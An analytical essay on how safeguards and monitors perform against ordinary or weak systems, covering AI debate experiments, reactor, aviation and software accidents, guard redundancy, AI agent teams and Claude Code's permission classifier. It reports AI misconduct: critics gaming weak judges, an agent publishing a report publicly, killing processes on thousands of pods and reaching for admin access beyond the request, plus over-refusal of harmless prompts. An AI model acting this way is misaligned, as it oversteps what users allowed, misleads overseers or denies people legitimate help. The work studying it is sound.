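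Searching through many plans makes this worse. Suppose the AI considers 1,000 plans, people would approve of only one, and the AI wrongly predicts approval for 1 percent of the others. About ten bad plans pass as well as the good one, so an AI that picks at random from these will choose a bad plan about 90 percent of the time. With an error rate of 0.01 percent, it would choose the good plan about 95 percent of the time. Garrabrant warns that a system like this can pursue what looks like a random goal.

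He doesn't think a proposal can really keep working as the AI gets weaker, but hopes that it can fail gracefully. A reader of his post compared a weak AI to a guard dog, which may bite an intruder in police uniform that a human guard would have let in. Owners can train the dog to recognise the police, or they can put it on a leash, which works even if the dog has poor judgement.

### How good is good enough

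*Robustness to scaling down more important than I thought*, a 2022 essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that robustness to scaling down matters even though the field has no solution for the ideal case. It applies the idea to the safety method as well as to the AI. Some researchers argue, for instance, that alignment reduces to interpretability, because anyone who could read everything an AI thinks would catch every problem before it happened. That argument requires complete or nearly complete interpretability, since tools that are merely good may miss the AI's dangerous thoughts.

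The essay makes the same point about aligning many AIs with many people. An AI perfectly aligned with one person might work out how to solve that problem better than its developers could. But it would have to understand what that person would want on full reflection, and developers will probably build an AI that "does what I ask without killing me" long before that.

One reader objected that any method may fail if its builders implement it badly. The author agreed that a flawed tool may still be useful, but said the essay was aimed only at the case for dropping all other lines of research, which depends on a nearly perfect tool. The author's example of a less demanding aim was interpretability just good enough to recognise particular behaviours, such as deception, that researchers had already described mathematically.

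A commenter on Garrabrant's post was less worried about scaling down, because developers can test whether a component performs well above the level at which the whole system would fail. This is a good answer when the component has a measurable job and a known threshold. In the approval example, the required error rate was about 1 in 10,000. If a tester sees no errors in n independent trials, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, so the tester would need about 30,000 trials without an error. That is feasible for a computer program if the tester knows what people would have approved of. However, the trials must resemble the cases the AI will meet in use, and a search through many plans tends to pick out the unusual cases where the AI's predictions are wrong.

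### What a system can do and what it will choose

A strong system can do anything a weak one can, so a bound on the harm H(s, b) that holds for every behaviour b available to the strong system also holds for the weak one.

Designers often prove that, under safeguard s, one option b* serves the system's goals best and the harm H(s, b*) is small. That guarantee applies only to a system that finds and chooses b*. A weak system may choose another option, perhaps a far more harmful one, that the designers ignored because no competent system would choose it.

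Game theory has examples of both. In a zero-sum game, one player gains exactly what the other loses. A minimax strategy minimizes a player's worst possible loss. Suppose a shopkeeper has one guard and two storerooms, with goods worth 3 in one and 1 in the other. A thief who picks the unguarded room takes everything in it. If the guard watches the richer room three-quarters of the time, at random, the shopkeeper loses an average of 3 × ¼ when the thief tries that room and 1 × ¾ when the thief tries the other. Both equal 0.75, so the average loss is the same whether the thief is highly intelligent or picks a room at random.

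A worst-case design may not be the best choice against a milder opponent. If the thief always goes to the poorer room out of habit, a guard who stayed there would reduce the loss to zero.

Deterrence, by contrast, works through the thief's own reasoning. Suppose the shopkeeper replaces the guard with cameras that catch half of all thieves, who must then pay a fine of 10. Stealing goods worth 3 now has an expected value of 3 − 5 = −2, so a thief who understands this stays away. A thief who thinks the chance of being caught is only one in ten expects to gain 2 and goes ahead. The fine doesn't deter an employee who takes a box home by mistake, because he isn't weighing the odds. Deterrence can also fail against more capable thieves, since dummy cameras may put off most thieves but not one who can tell they are fake.

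### Li's auction experiments

Economists can measure how much an incentive depends on the people it is meant to influence. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. If that is $10 and you bid $11, the extra dollar matters only when the highest rival bid is between $10 and $11, and then you pay more than it is worth to you. Bidding less than $10 can only make you miss out on an item you would have been glad to buy.

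In an ascending clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. A bidder who values the item at $10 gets the same result by staying in until the price reaches $10 as by bidding $10 in a sealed-bid second-price auction, so a perfect reasoner would do equally well in either format. Yet people bid honestly more often with the clock. Li (2017) offers an explanation in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. He calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at the first point where a player might depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of sticking to it.

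The clock auction passes this test. While the price is below $10, quitting gains nothing, and staying in until $10 can't lose anything. The sealed-bid auction fails it, because bidding $11 might win the item for $6, while bidding $10 might not win it at all. To see that bidding $10 is still better, a bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when someone who can't reason this way could still recognise it as best.

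He tested the theory on 144 Ohio State University students, who played in groups of four. Each group used one auction format, either sealed bids or the clock, for ten ordinary rounds and then ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount. In a third game, players received cash prizes in order of priority. In one version they submitted ranked lists beforehand, and in the other they took turns choosing. The table shows the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest true value in the auctions, and how often the prize game ended differently than it would have if everyone had played their best strategy.

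| Game | Rounds | Sealed bids or lists | Clock or taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Ordinary auction | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar auction | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Unfamiliar auction | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Cash prizes | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| Cash prizes | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

The errors were large compared with the profit of about $4 that the winner of an ordinary auction could expect if everybody bid honestly. In the prize game, 29 percent of the lists were wrong, although a correct list only had to put four sums of money in descending order.

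The experiment is strong evidence that the format matters, but weaker evidence for Li's explanation. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022), in *Obviousness around the clock*, repeated the auctions in Berlin and got almost the same results. They also added a format in which people submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock play out the result. After the first few rounds, this passive clock removed about half of the difference between the two original formats, although the best strategy was no more obvious, in Li's sense, than in an ordinary sealed-bid auction. Letting people bid live on the clock removed only another 12 percent, which was not statistically significant, and the rest came from seeing rivals drop out. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) suggests that a clock helps because it prompts bidders to compare neighbouring prices, which choosing a single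 sealed bid does not.

AI bidders also differ in how much they need this help. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's bids deviated from honest ones by 10.7 percent in the sealed format and 0.8 percent with a clock. People deviated by 9.3 and 3.5 percent. GPT-5-mini, a later model that reasons before it answers, deviated by 1.4 percent in the sealed format. The sealed auction's incentive for honesty therefore worked well on the stronger model but poorly on the weaker one. With the clock, GPT-5-mini immediately stated the best strategy but never completed the price-by-price procedure, so it produced no usable bids.

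### AI debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AIs argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides who is right. If each debater can expose the other's false claims, the best way to win is to defend the truth. The method depends on the debaters' skill, because an honest debater who can't find the flaw in a false argument may lose.

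A weak debater may also believe the wrong answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a debater that sincerely believes a falsehood could argue for it as effectively as its opponent argues for the truth. In its experiments, models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. The questions were subjective and had no correct answer, so the result doesn't measure how often mistaken debaters mislead judges, but it suggests that debate may handle honest mistakes less well than lies.

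The mathematical case for debate shows that the debater with the right answer has a winning strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Tosca Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) objects that the debater may not find it, and constructs a small example. Two debaters repeatedly face the same yes-or-no question without knowing the answer. The first gives an answer and one of two arguments. One argument makes the judge reach the right verdict whatever the second debater replies, while the other lets the second debater determine the verdict.

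The first debater keeps using a combination of answer and argument until it loses. If the second debater always objects, the first drops each wrong combination after one loss and makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. If the second debater instead gives in whenever it can, there is a 1-in-4 chance that the first debater starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument and keeps winning with them for ever. Minimising worst-case losses doesn't rule out a second debater this weak, because any second debater loses every round against a perfect first debater. The debaters do better in this example if they minimise only avoidable losses. In another example, opposing debaters who do this can still be wrong in half the rounds, while cooperating ones are wrong at most once.

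Experiments suggest how capable the critic must be. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its solution, and a second copy of that model said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table compares this setup with "consultancy", in which the judge hears only from the model that proposed the solution. The gain is in points on a 100-point accuracy score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

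| Debaters and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped the three most capable pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. The debater was better than the judge at solving the problems in all five pairs, but the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions only in the three that debate helped. In the other two, the judges also did less checking once a critic was present, and tended to summarise its opinion instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and a simpler prompt halved the gain for the larger Qwen pair. Still, Elasky and colleagues sensibly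 propose measuring whether the critic beats the judge, and whether the judge checks what the critic says, before anyone relies on debate.

The effect of debate depends on the judge, even when the debaters stay the same. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known technologies. People who read a debate went from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct, while those who questioned a single AI adviser did not improve. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, with a gain of 6.9 points from debate and a loss of 1.3 from a single adviser. Results for AI judges in the 2026 study were mixed. In one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though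 the fall may be due to chance. The AI judges started with far fewer wrong answers than the people did, so they had fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers that they could change to wrong ones.

Relative scale becomes a problem when developers use debate for training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) trained a single Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. In early runs the critic came to win almost every debate, as its critiques grew longer and the judge, a weaker model, favoured length. The critic had the same abilities as the solver, but its role made the game easier to exploit. This counts against the doubt of a reader of Garrabrant's post, who questioned whether relative scale was as fundamental as the other two kinds of robustness because parts trained in the same way should end up about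 equally powerful.

Limiting critiques to 150 words restored the balance, and debate then worked better than training against the judge alone, where the model learned to get the judge to accept wrong solutions. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with debate, compared with 72.6 percent without it, and then held up as training continued. When Kenton and colleagues made the judge weaker still, the model learned to fool it sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this. The word limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

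### An AI that notices its own new abilities

Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should detect its own new abilities and pause until somebody has approved them. This safeguard depends on the AI knowing what it can do, and a weak system may not know.

The AI could miss a new ability because it has never tried the task, or because it succeeds only occasionally, as present models often do. If it succeeds one time in five and tests itself three times, the chance that it fails every time and misses the ability is 0.8³, or about 51 percent. With ten tests, the chance falls to about 11 percent. The AI could also improve in steps too small to count as new abilities, and reach a dangerous level without ever pausing.

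For a weak system, a separate program could provide part of this safeguard by running a fixed set of tests after every update and stopping the AI if its scores leave an approved range. Like the leash, this doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. But it would detect only the abilities someone had thought to test, and it could miss one that appeared between updates, which is the case the original proposal was designed to catch.

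## Protective devices and backups that cause accidents

A safeguard can work as its designers intended and still cause an accident, even if its worst-case guarantee holds. Accidents in a reactor, an airliner and millions of office computers are examples. People studied these cases because they went badly, so they are good evidence of how safeguards cause harm but not of how often they do.

### The Fermi 1 reactor

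Liquid sodium cooled the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan, flowing up through the core from a chamber below. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) explains that, as the design neared completion, somebody worried that if the core melted, molten fuel might collect at the bottom of the chamber and restart the nuclear chain reaction. The designers added a cone to spread the falling fuel and covered the cone with six sheets of zirconium, which has a high melting point. Touran (2022) dates this addition to 1959, four years before the reactor first ran.

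Two of the sheets came loose, and at least one of them lodged under the core, where it blocked about 97 percent of the coolant flow to some of the fuel. In June 1966, instruments showed sodium leaving one fuel assembly 20 to 25 percent hotter than the others. By August the difference was 40 to 47 percent. The operators thought the thermometers might be faulty, so they moved four assemblies to check and restarted the reactor on 4 October. The next day, at about 15 percent power, radiation alarms went off and the operators shut the reactor down. Two assemblies had partly melted. According to the NRC's *Fermi*, a summary by the US nuclear regulator, no abnormal amount of radiation escaped, but the reactor stayed shut for three years and nine months.

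Workers retrieved one crumpled sheet in March 1968 and found another that November. In *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, Costello (1969) considered the second sheet the more likely cause because it had a larger flat surface. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* mentions a theory that the flowing sodium tore the sheets from their screws, though Costello noted that the second sheet was bent the wrong way for that.

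The sheets were not worth having, because they would have been useful only after a serious meltdown, which never happened, and they caused a minor one. Lochbaum argues that the designers could have prevented the accident by asking what would happen if a sheet broke loose. He writes that workers later removed both the sheets and the cone, having decided that the cone had no useful safety function, but the operators' reports describe removing only the sheets.

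The engineers still added protection before the restart. They fitted flow guards to the inlets of the fuel assemblies in the high-pressure part of the core and installed new monitors. Government advisers agreed in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) that the guards made the plant safer. The company was now also considering how its safety devices might fail, and it proposed a detector to check that small openings in another safety system had not become plugged.

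### Germanwings Flight 9525

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required airliners to have cockpit doors that hijackers could not break down. On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit at 38,000 feet. According to the *Final Report* (2016) by BEA, France's air accident investigators, within half a minute the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About four minutes after the captain left, someone pressed the keypad to ask for entry. People outside also called on the interphone, knocked, and finally struck the door hard. The aircraft hit a mountain less than eleven minutes after the captain left, killing all 150 people on board.

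The door's designers had allowed for pilots who collapse. Cabin crew can enter an emergency code, which sounds a buzzer in the cockpit, and if nobody responds within 15 seconds, the door unlocks for five seconds. But a pilot can keep the door locked by moving a switch to "LOCK", which also disables the keypad for five minutes. This override makes sense against hijackers, who might force a flight attendant to reveal the code. The BEA found that the people who wrote the rules had assumed the threat would come from outside and had not fully considered one from inside.

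In this accident, a door designed to stop one kind of adversary helped another, a co-pilot who was deliberately crashing the aircraft. It is therefore not an example of a safeguard harming an ordinary system. The emergency code covered the ordinary failure, a pilot falling ill.

The BEA still considered hijacking the greater danger and recommended no change to the door. It looked at fingerprint readers, a key for the departing pilot to carry, and moving the door behind the lavatory, but concluded that these ideas either weakened security or added cost with little or no security benefit. European regulators recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times. The BEA thought this could help, since a trained flight attendant could open the door and having someone else there might deter a suicidal pilot. But some pilots had crashed aircraft deliberately with a colleague beside them, and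 the additional person could also be a threat.

Another safeguard, the grounding of medically unfit pilots, may have contributed to the accident. Authorities rely partly on pilots to report their own illnesses, and the co-pilot did not report his psychotic symptoms, probably because he was afraid of losing his right to fly. Some countries now let pilots fly while taking certain antidepressants under close supervision. The BEA cites studies that found this improves safety, because pilots might otherwise hide their depression and fly without supervision.

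### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, watches computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can start before malicious programs and block them. A fault there can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a feature the company introduced that February to detect attacks on the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. Testers missed the mismatch because all their test files had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never tried to read the missing value.

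On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out an update that required its Falcon security software to check a 21st input value, but Falcon had only 20. The program that checked updates was written for 21 values, so it approved the file. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. Millions of machines went down, and no attacker was involved.

CrowdStrike would have limited the damage if it had first released the update to a small group of computers. It sends such updates to keep up with rapidly changing attacks, which may have made a slower release seem unattractive. The company has since introduced staged releases, let customers choose when to install updates, and added a check that stops the software from reading past the end of the list. Staged releases leave the last computers to be updated without the newest defences for longer, but this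 drawback seems small for most users.

It is harder to judge whether Falcon was worth having, because CrowdStrike doesn't estimate how many attacks it prevents. About 99 percent of the Windows installations were online again by 29 July, so few customers had removed it by then. A bank that criminals regularly target has good reason to keep it. The case is weaker for a computer that only displays departure times, because attackers may never target it but the update could still crash it.

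### Complex systems and safer industries

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies make accidents inevitable. Their parts interact in ways nobody fully understands, and they are tightly coupled, meaning trouble in one part spreads before people can stop it. For example, a minor fault at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 became a crisis partly because the operators misunderstood what was happening. On this view, a new safety device prevents some failures but also makes the system more complex and harder to understand.

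The CrowdStrike outage fits this description well, because the faulty file reached computers around the world before anyone could stop it. Fermi 1 fits only partly. Its operators didn't understand how the added part was affecting the coolant, but they had about four months of warnings, so tight coupling doesn't explain why they failed to prevent the damage.

Defenders of layered protection reply that aviation and nuclear power became much safer during the decades when engineers were adding layers. This is good evidence against the idea that added protection usually backfires, but it doesn't show that every layer helped, because aircraft engines, training and accident investigation also improved.

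These industries also check how safety devices affect the rest of the system. US aircraft rules, which Farnam Street quotes, require designers to consider systems "separately and in relation to other systems". When a device causes an accident, investigators can recommend changing it. AI developers could similarly learn from the problems that safeguards designed for a hostile superintelligence cause in everyday use.

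### Sagan on adding guards

After September 11, many experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure.

A backup can cause an accident by introducing what engineers call a common-mode error, a single fault that defeats every layer at once. Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* gives Sagan's example of adding two engines to an aircraft, which makes it less likely to lose all its engines but more likely to have one explode and bring it down. Similarly, each guard added to a force might be working for the attackers.

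Sagan's other two reasons concern how people behave. Guards may shirk because they expect their colleagues to deal with any trouble. Managers may take greater risks because they feel well protected, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher, examined the numbers Sagan used to illustrate shirking. As Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, explains, Sagan's model begins with a single guard who is 75 percent effective. Each additional guard then reduces everybody's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn also tried reducing it by 15 percent or 5 percent of its current value. If the guards succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them stops an attack is:

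| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15 percent | Each loses 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, the best number of guards is two, while in the last column security keeps improving as guards are added. No published data showed which column was closest to the truth, but Bunn doubted the first column because many sites employ large guard forces, and the people who run those sites evidently don't think six guards are useless.

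Adding guards can also make each guard more effective. Guards at some US nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues, they might stay and fight. A larger force can also assign two people to every critical task, so that a single traitor cannot act alone. But Bunn warns that a site that expands its force in a hurry may do fewer background checks and overwork its existing guards. He suggests using mock attacks to collect data on forces of different sizes.

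Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is at real sites.

### The best number of guards

Adding guards can increase the total risk even if nobody shirks. Suppose each guard independently fails to stop a threat with probability 0.01, and causes an accident of its own with probability 0.0002. If the threat appears with probability q, the total risk with n guards is approximately

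q × 0.01ⁿ + 0.0002n.

Each guard makes the first term a hundred times smaller but adds the same amount to the second. The table gives the total risk per 10,000 occasions:

| Guards | Threat certain | Threat 1 time in 100 | Threat 1 time in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 102 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

If the threat is certain, two guards are best. Adding a third raises the risk from about 5.0 to 6.0 in 10,000, much as extra channels can raise it in a flight computer. One guard is enough if the threat appears once in a hundred occasions, and even one does more harm than good if the threat appears once in ten thousand. A designer who assumes an AI is hostile may therefore choose the right number of safeguards for a hostile AI but too many for an ordinary one.

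This calculation treats the threat and an accident caused by a guard as equally harmful. If the threat is certain and would do a thousand times as much harm as such an accident, four guards are best. People who fear human extinction therefore have reason to accept many more guards than people who fear losing a file.

A shared weakness would make extra guards less useful. Suppose one-tenth of each guard's failures come from a cause that disables every guard at once. If the threat is certain to occur, the risk with two guards rises from 5.0 to 14.8 in 10,000. Adding a third guard would raise it further, to 16.0, so it would be much better to remove the shared cause.

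The second guard reduces the risk from 102 to 5 in 10,000, so overcompensation would cancel its benefit only if managers took the same risk about twenty times as often. This calculation leaves out other burdens, such as alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms that are usually false.

### Diffusion of responsibility in AI teams

Psychologists call this kind of shirking diffusion of responsibility. In an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people overheard what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only witness, 85 percent helped, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others could also hear, according to tianpan.co's *The AI Bystander Effect* (2026). If five people each had an independent 31 percent chance of helping, the victim would have an 84 percent chance of getting help from at least one, about the same as with a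 single witness.

Teams of AI agents may have the same problem. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported that agents trained to behave safely on their own could behave less safely as a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. They compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model. One copy acted as manager and divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. None of the agents had a hostile role.

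In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but they couldn't do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treating 27 people at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445. Srinivasan and colleagues measured safety by the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

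Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview (the most capable model), about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two. But the gap didn't always grow with capability. In a second task, where agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

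Srinivasan and colleagues looked for diffusion of responsibility by having another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview's teams did all three less often than single agents. Coders tended to finish their own part and leave problems elsewhere alone. This is often sensible when following instructions, but it can leave nobody in charge of the whole program.

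They then estimated how much each arrangement improved on the basic team in the sepsis task, and how much of the improvement remained after they accounted for testing, noticing and fixing:

| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught, in points | Gain remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
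| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours statistically account for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage. This supports the diffusion explanation but doesn't prove it, because more cautious agents might both test more and treat more patients. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements, although its instructions required evidence from the text. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

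The most reliable remedy was to combine a safety lead with a safety document. The lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. The manager wrote the document before dividing up the work, and it set out what a safe program had to do. The document seems to have made the coders more cautious without making them test more. In the sepsis task, the combination brought teams to about the level of single agents that had been told they were responsible for safety. It also nearly closed the gap in the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. In a third set of tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead made teams of the older Opus 4.1 score higher on ethics than a single agent did.

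Adding reviewers was much less reliable. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. None consistently closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety didn't reliably work either. The reviewers are the closest equivalent here to Sagan's extra guards. They often failed to help, but the results don't show that they made teams less safe. The safety lead was also an added safeguard, and it helped because one agent had both the duty and the power to fix problems.

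Other companies' models may behave differently. The safety score in the sepsis task also has no penalty for treating healthy people, so a program that treated everybody would get a perfect score.

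## False alarms, workarounds and distrust

Safeguards can change people's behaviour in ways besides making guards shirk. An operator who has heard a hundred false alarms may ignore the next one, a worker may find a way round a rule that slows the job down, and people may help less willingly if a rule makes them feel like suspects. A worst-case bound calculated as if these people's behaviour were fixed leaves out such changes.

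### How many alarms are real

Suppose a monitor checks every action an AI takes. It detects 99 percent of attacks, and its false-positive rate is 0.1 percent, so it also flags one harmless action in a thousand. Let p be the share of actions that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the monitor detects, and f its false-positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

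If one action in 100,000 is an attack, ten million actions contain 100 attacks, and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless actions, so only about 1 percent of its alarms are real. The same monitor does much better when attacks are common:

| Share of actions that are attacks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
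| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

An engineer designing a monitor for a hostile AI may reasonably plan for the first row. The monitor is just as accurate on an ordinary system, where it would still catch 99 percent of attacks. But shutting the AI down at every alarm, which makes sense in the first row, would stop it about a hundred times for each real attack in the last row.

In the last row, the false-positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold for half the alarms to be real. Adding a second monitor could raise that share to 91 percent, if it has the same error rates, makes its mistakes independently and examines only what the first one flagged. Of the ten million actions, about 98 attacks and 10 harmless actions would then still be flagged. Two monitors that react to the same suspicious-looking words wouldn't be independent, though. Often the second check is a person, who has to stay alert while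 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

### Permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts. Most of the commands are routine, so approving them isn't necessarily careless. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude submits for approval, so they push back when they look closely.

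Anthropic also tested how often people notice a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. An automated classifier, which Anthropic was introducing to replace the prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

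The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain this decline, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved fastest. Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work. They may also have cared less because the code wasn't theirs, so developers protecting their own files might refuse more than 13.6 percent. Anthropic was also making a case for its own product, which is another reason the figure may be low.

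The testers would have to do far better to add much to the classifier. They refused only 6 commands that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, and it would have required a prompt for every action.

The classifier also deals with ordinary failures. Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices, none of which involved an attacker:

- When Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
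- In a long session, it tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and to delete training jobs in progress on hundreds of chips.
- An employee asked it to set up read-only access to billing, and it reached for a role with full administrative control.

The classifier stopped all three because it checks what an action would do and whether the user asked for it. The check doesn't depend on whether the agent is hostile or mistaken, just as a majority vote doesn't depend on why a channel sent a wrong value. With this kind of monitor, alarms about both accidents and attacks are useful, so the share of useful alarms may be higher than the table suggests.

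At present, the classifier may mostly prevent accidents. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tested agents by hiding instructions in the material they read. Even without any checks, Anthropic's latest models carried out the attack only 0.09 percent of the time, which left little for the classifier to improve. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. Users chose between the two modes themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

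Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the classifier. At Gusto, a software company that uses it, about 10 percent of sessions include at least one blocked action. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful, but some of those actions may have been harmless. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, so a classifier with too many false positives would bring back the prompts it replaced.

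### Harmless requests that AI models refuse

A chatbot may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the question sounds violent. Researchers call this over-refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measures it as the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts that a model refuses, either outright or by avoiding an answer.

The rate of false refusals depends heavily on the prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models from several companies refused between 0.4 and 2.8 percent of harmless prompts on XSTest, an older test. They refused between 15.2 and 45.2 percent on FalseReject, a newer test whose prompts are harder for models to recognise as harmless. Developers have apparently dealt with the familiar cases, but models still often refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous in a new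 way.

A provider's classifier may stop a request before or while the model answers, the model may refuse it, or a filter may remove the finished answer. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless prompts, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4 percent of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2 percent. Retraining the model to refuse less would therefore address only about a quarter of these false alarms.

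Everyday rates are certainly lower, because the test prompts are designed to cause mistakes. Suppose that one harmless request in a thousand resembles them, and that the classifier blocks 17.4 percent of those and no other harmless requests. It would block about 17 harmless requests in every 100,000. If there were also one attack for every 100,000 harmless requests, and the classifier caught it, about 5 percent of its blocks would be justified. A provider that fears a catastrophe might accept this. But a nurse who asks what dose of a drug is fatal may need the answer quickly, and a refusal could then cause harm that would not have occurred without the classifier.

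### Users who switch the safeguard off

People who find a safeguard tiresome may approve requests without reading them or bypass the safeguard. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered Python or Node, which can run almost any code, so in practice those rules allowed nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission prompts turned off altogether.

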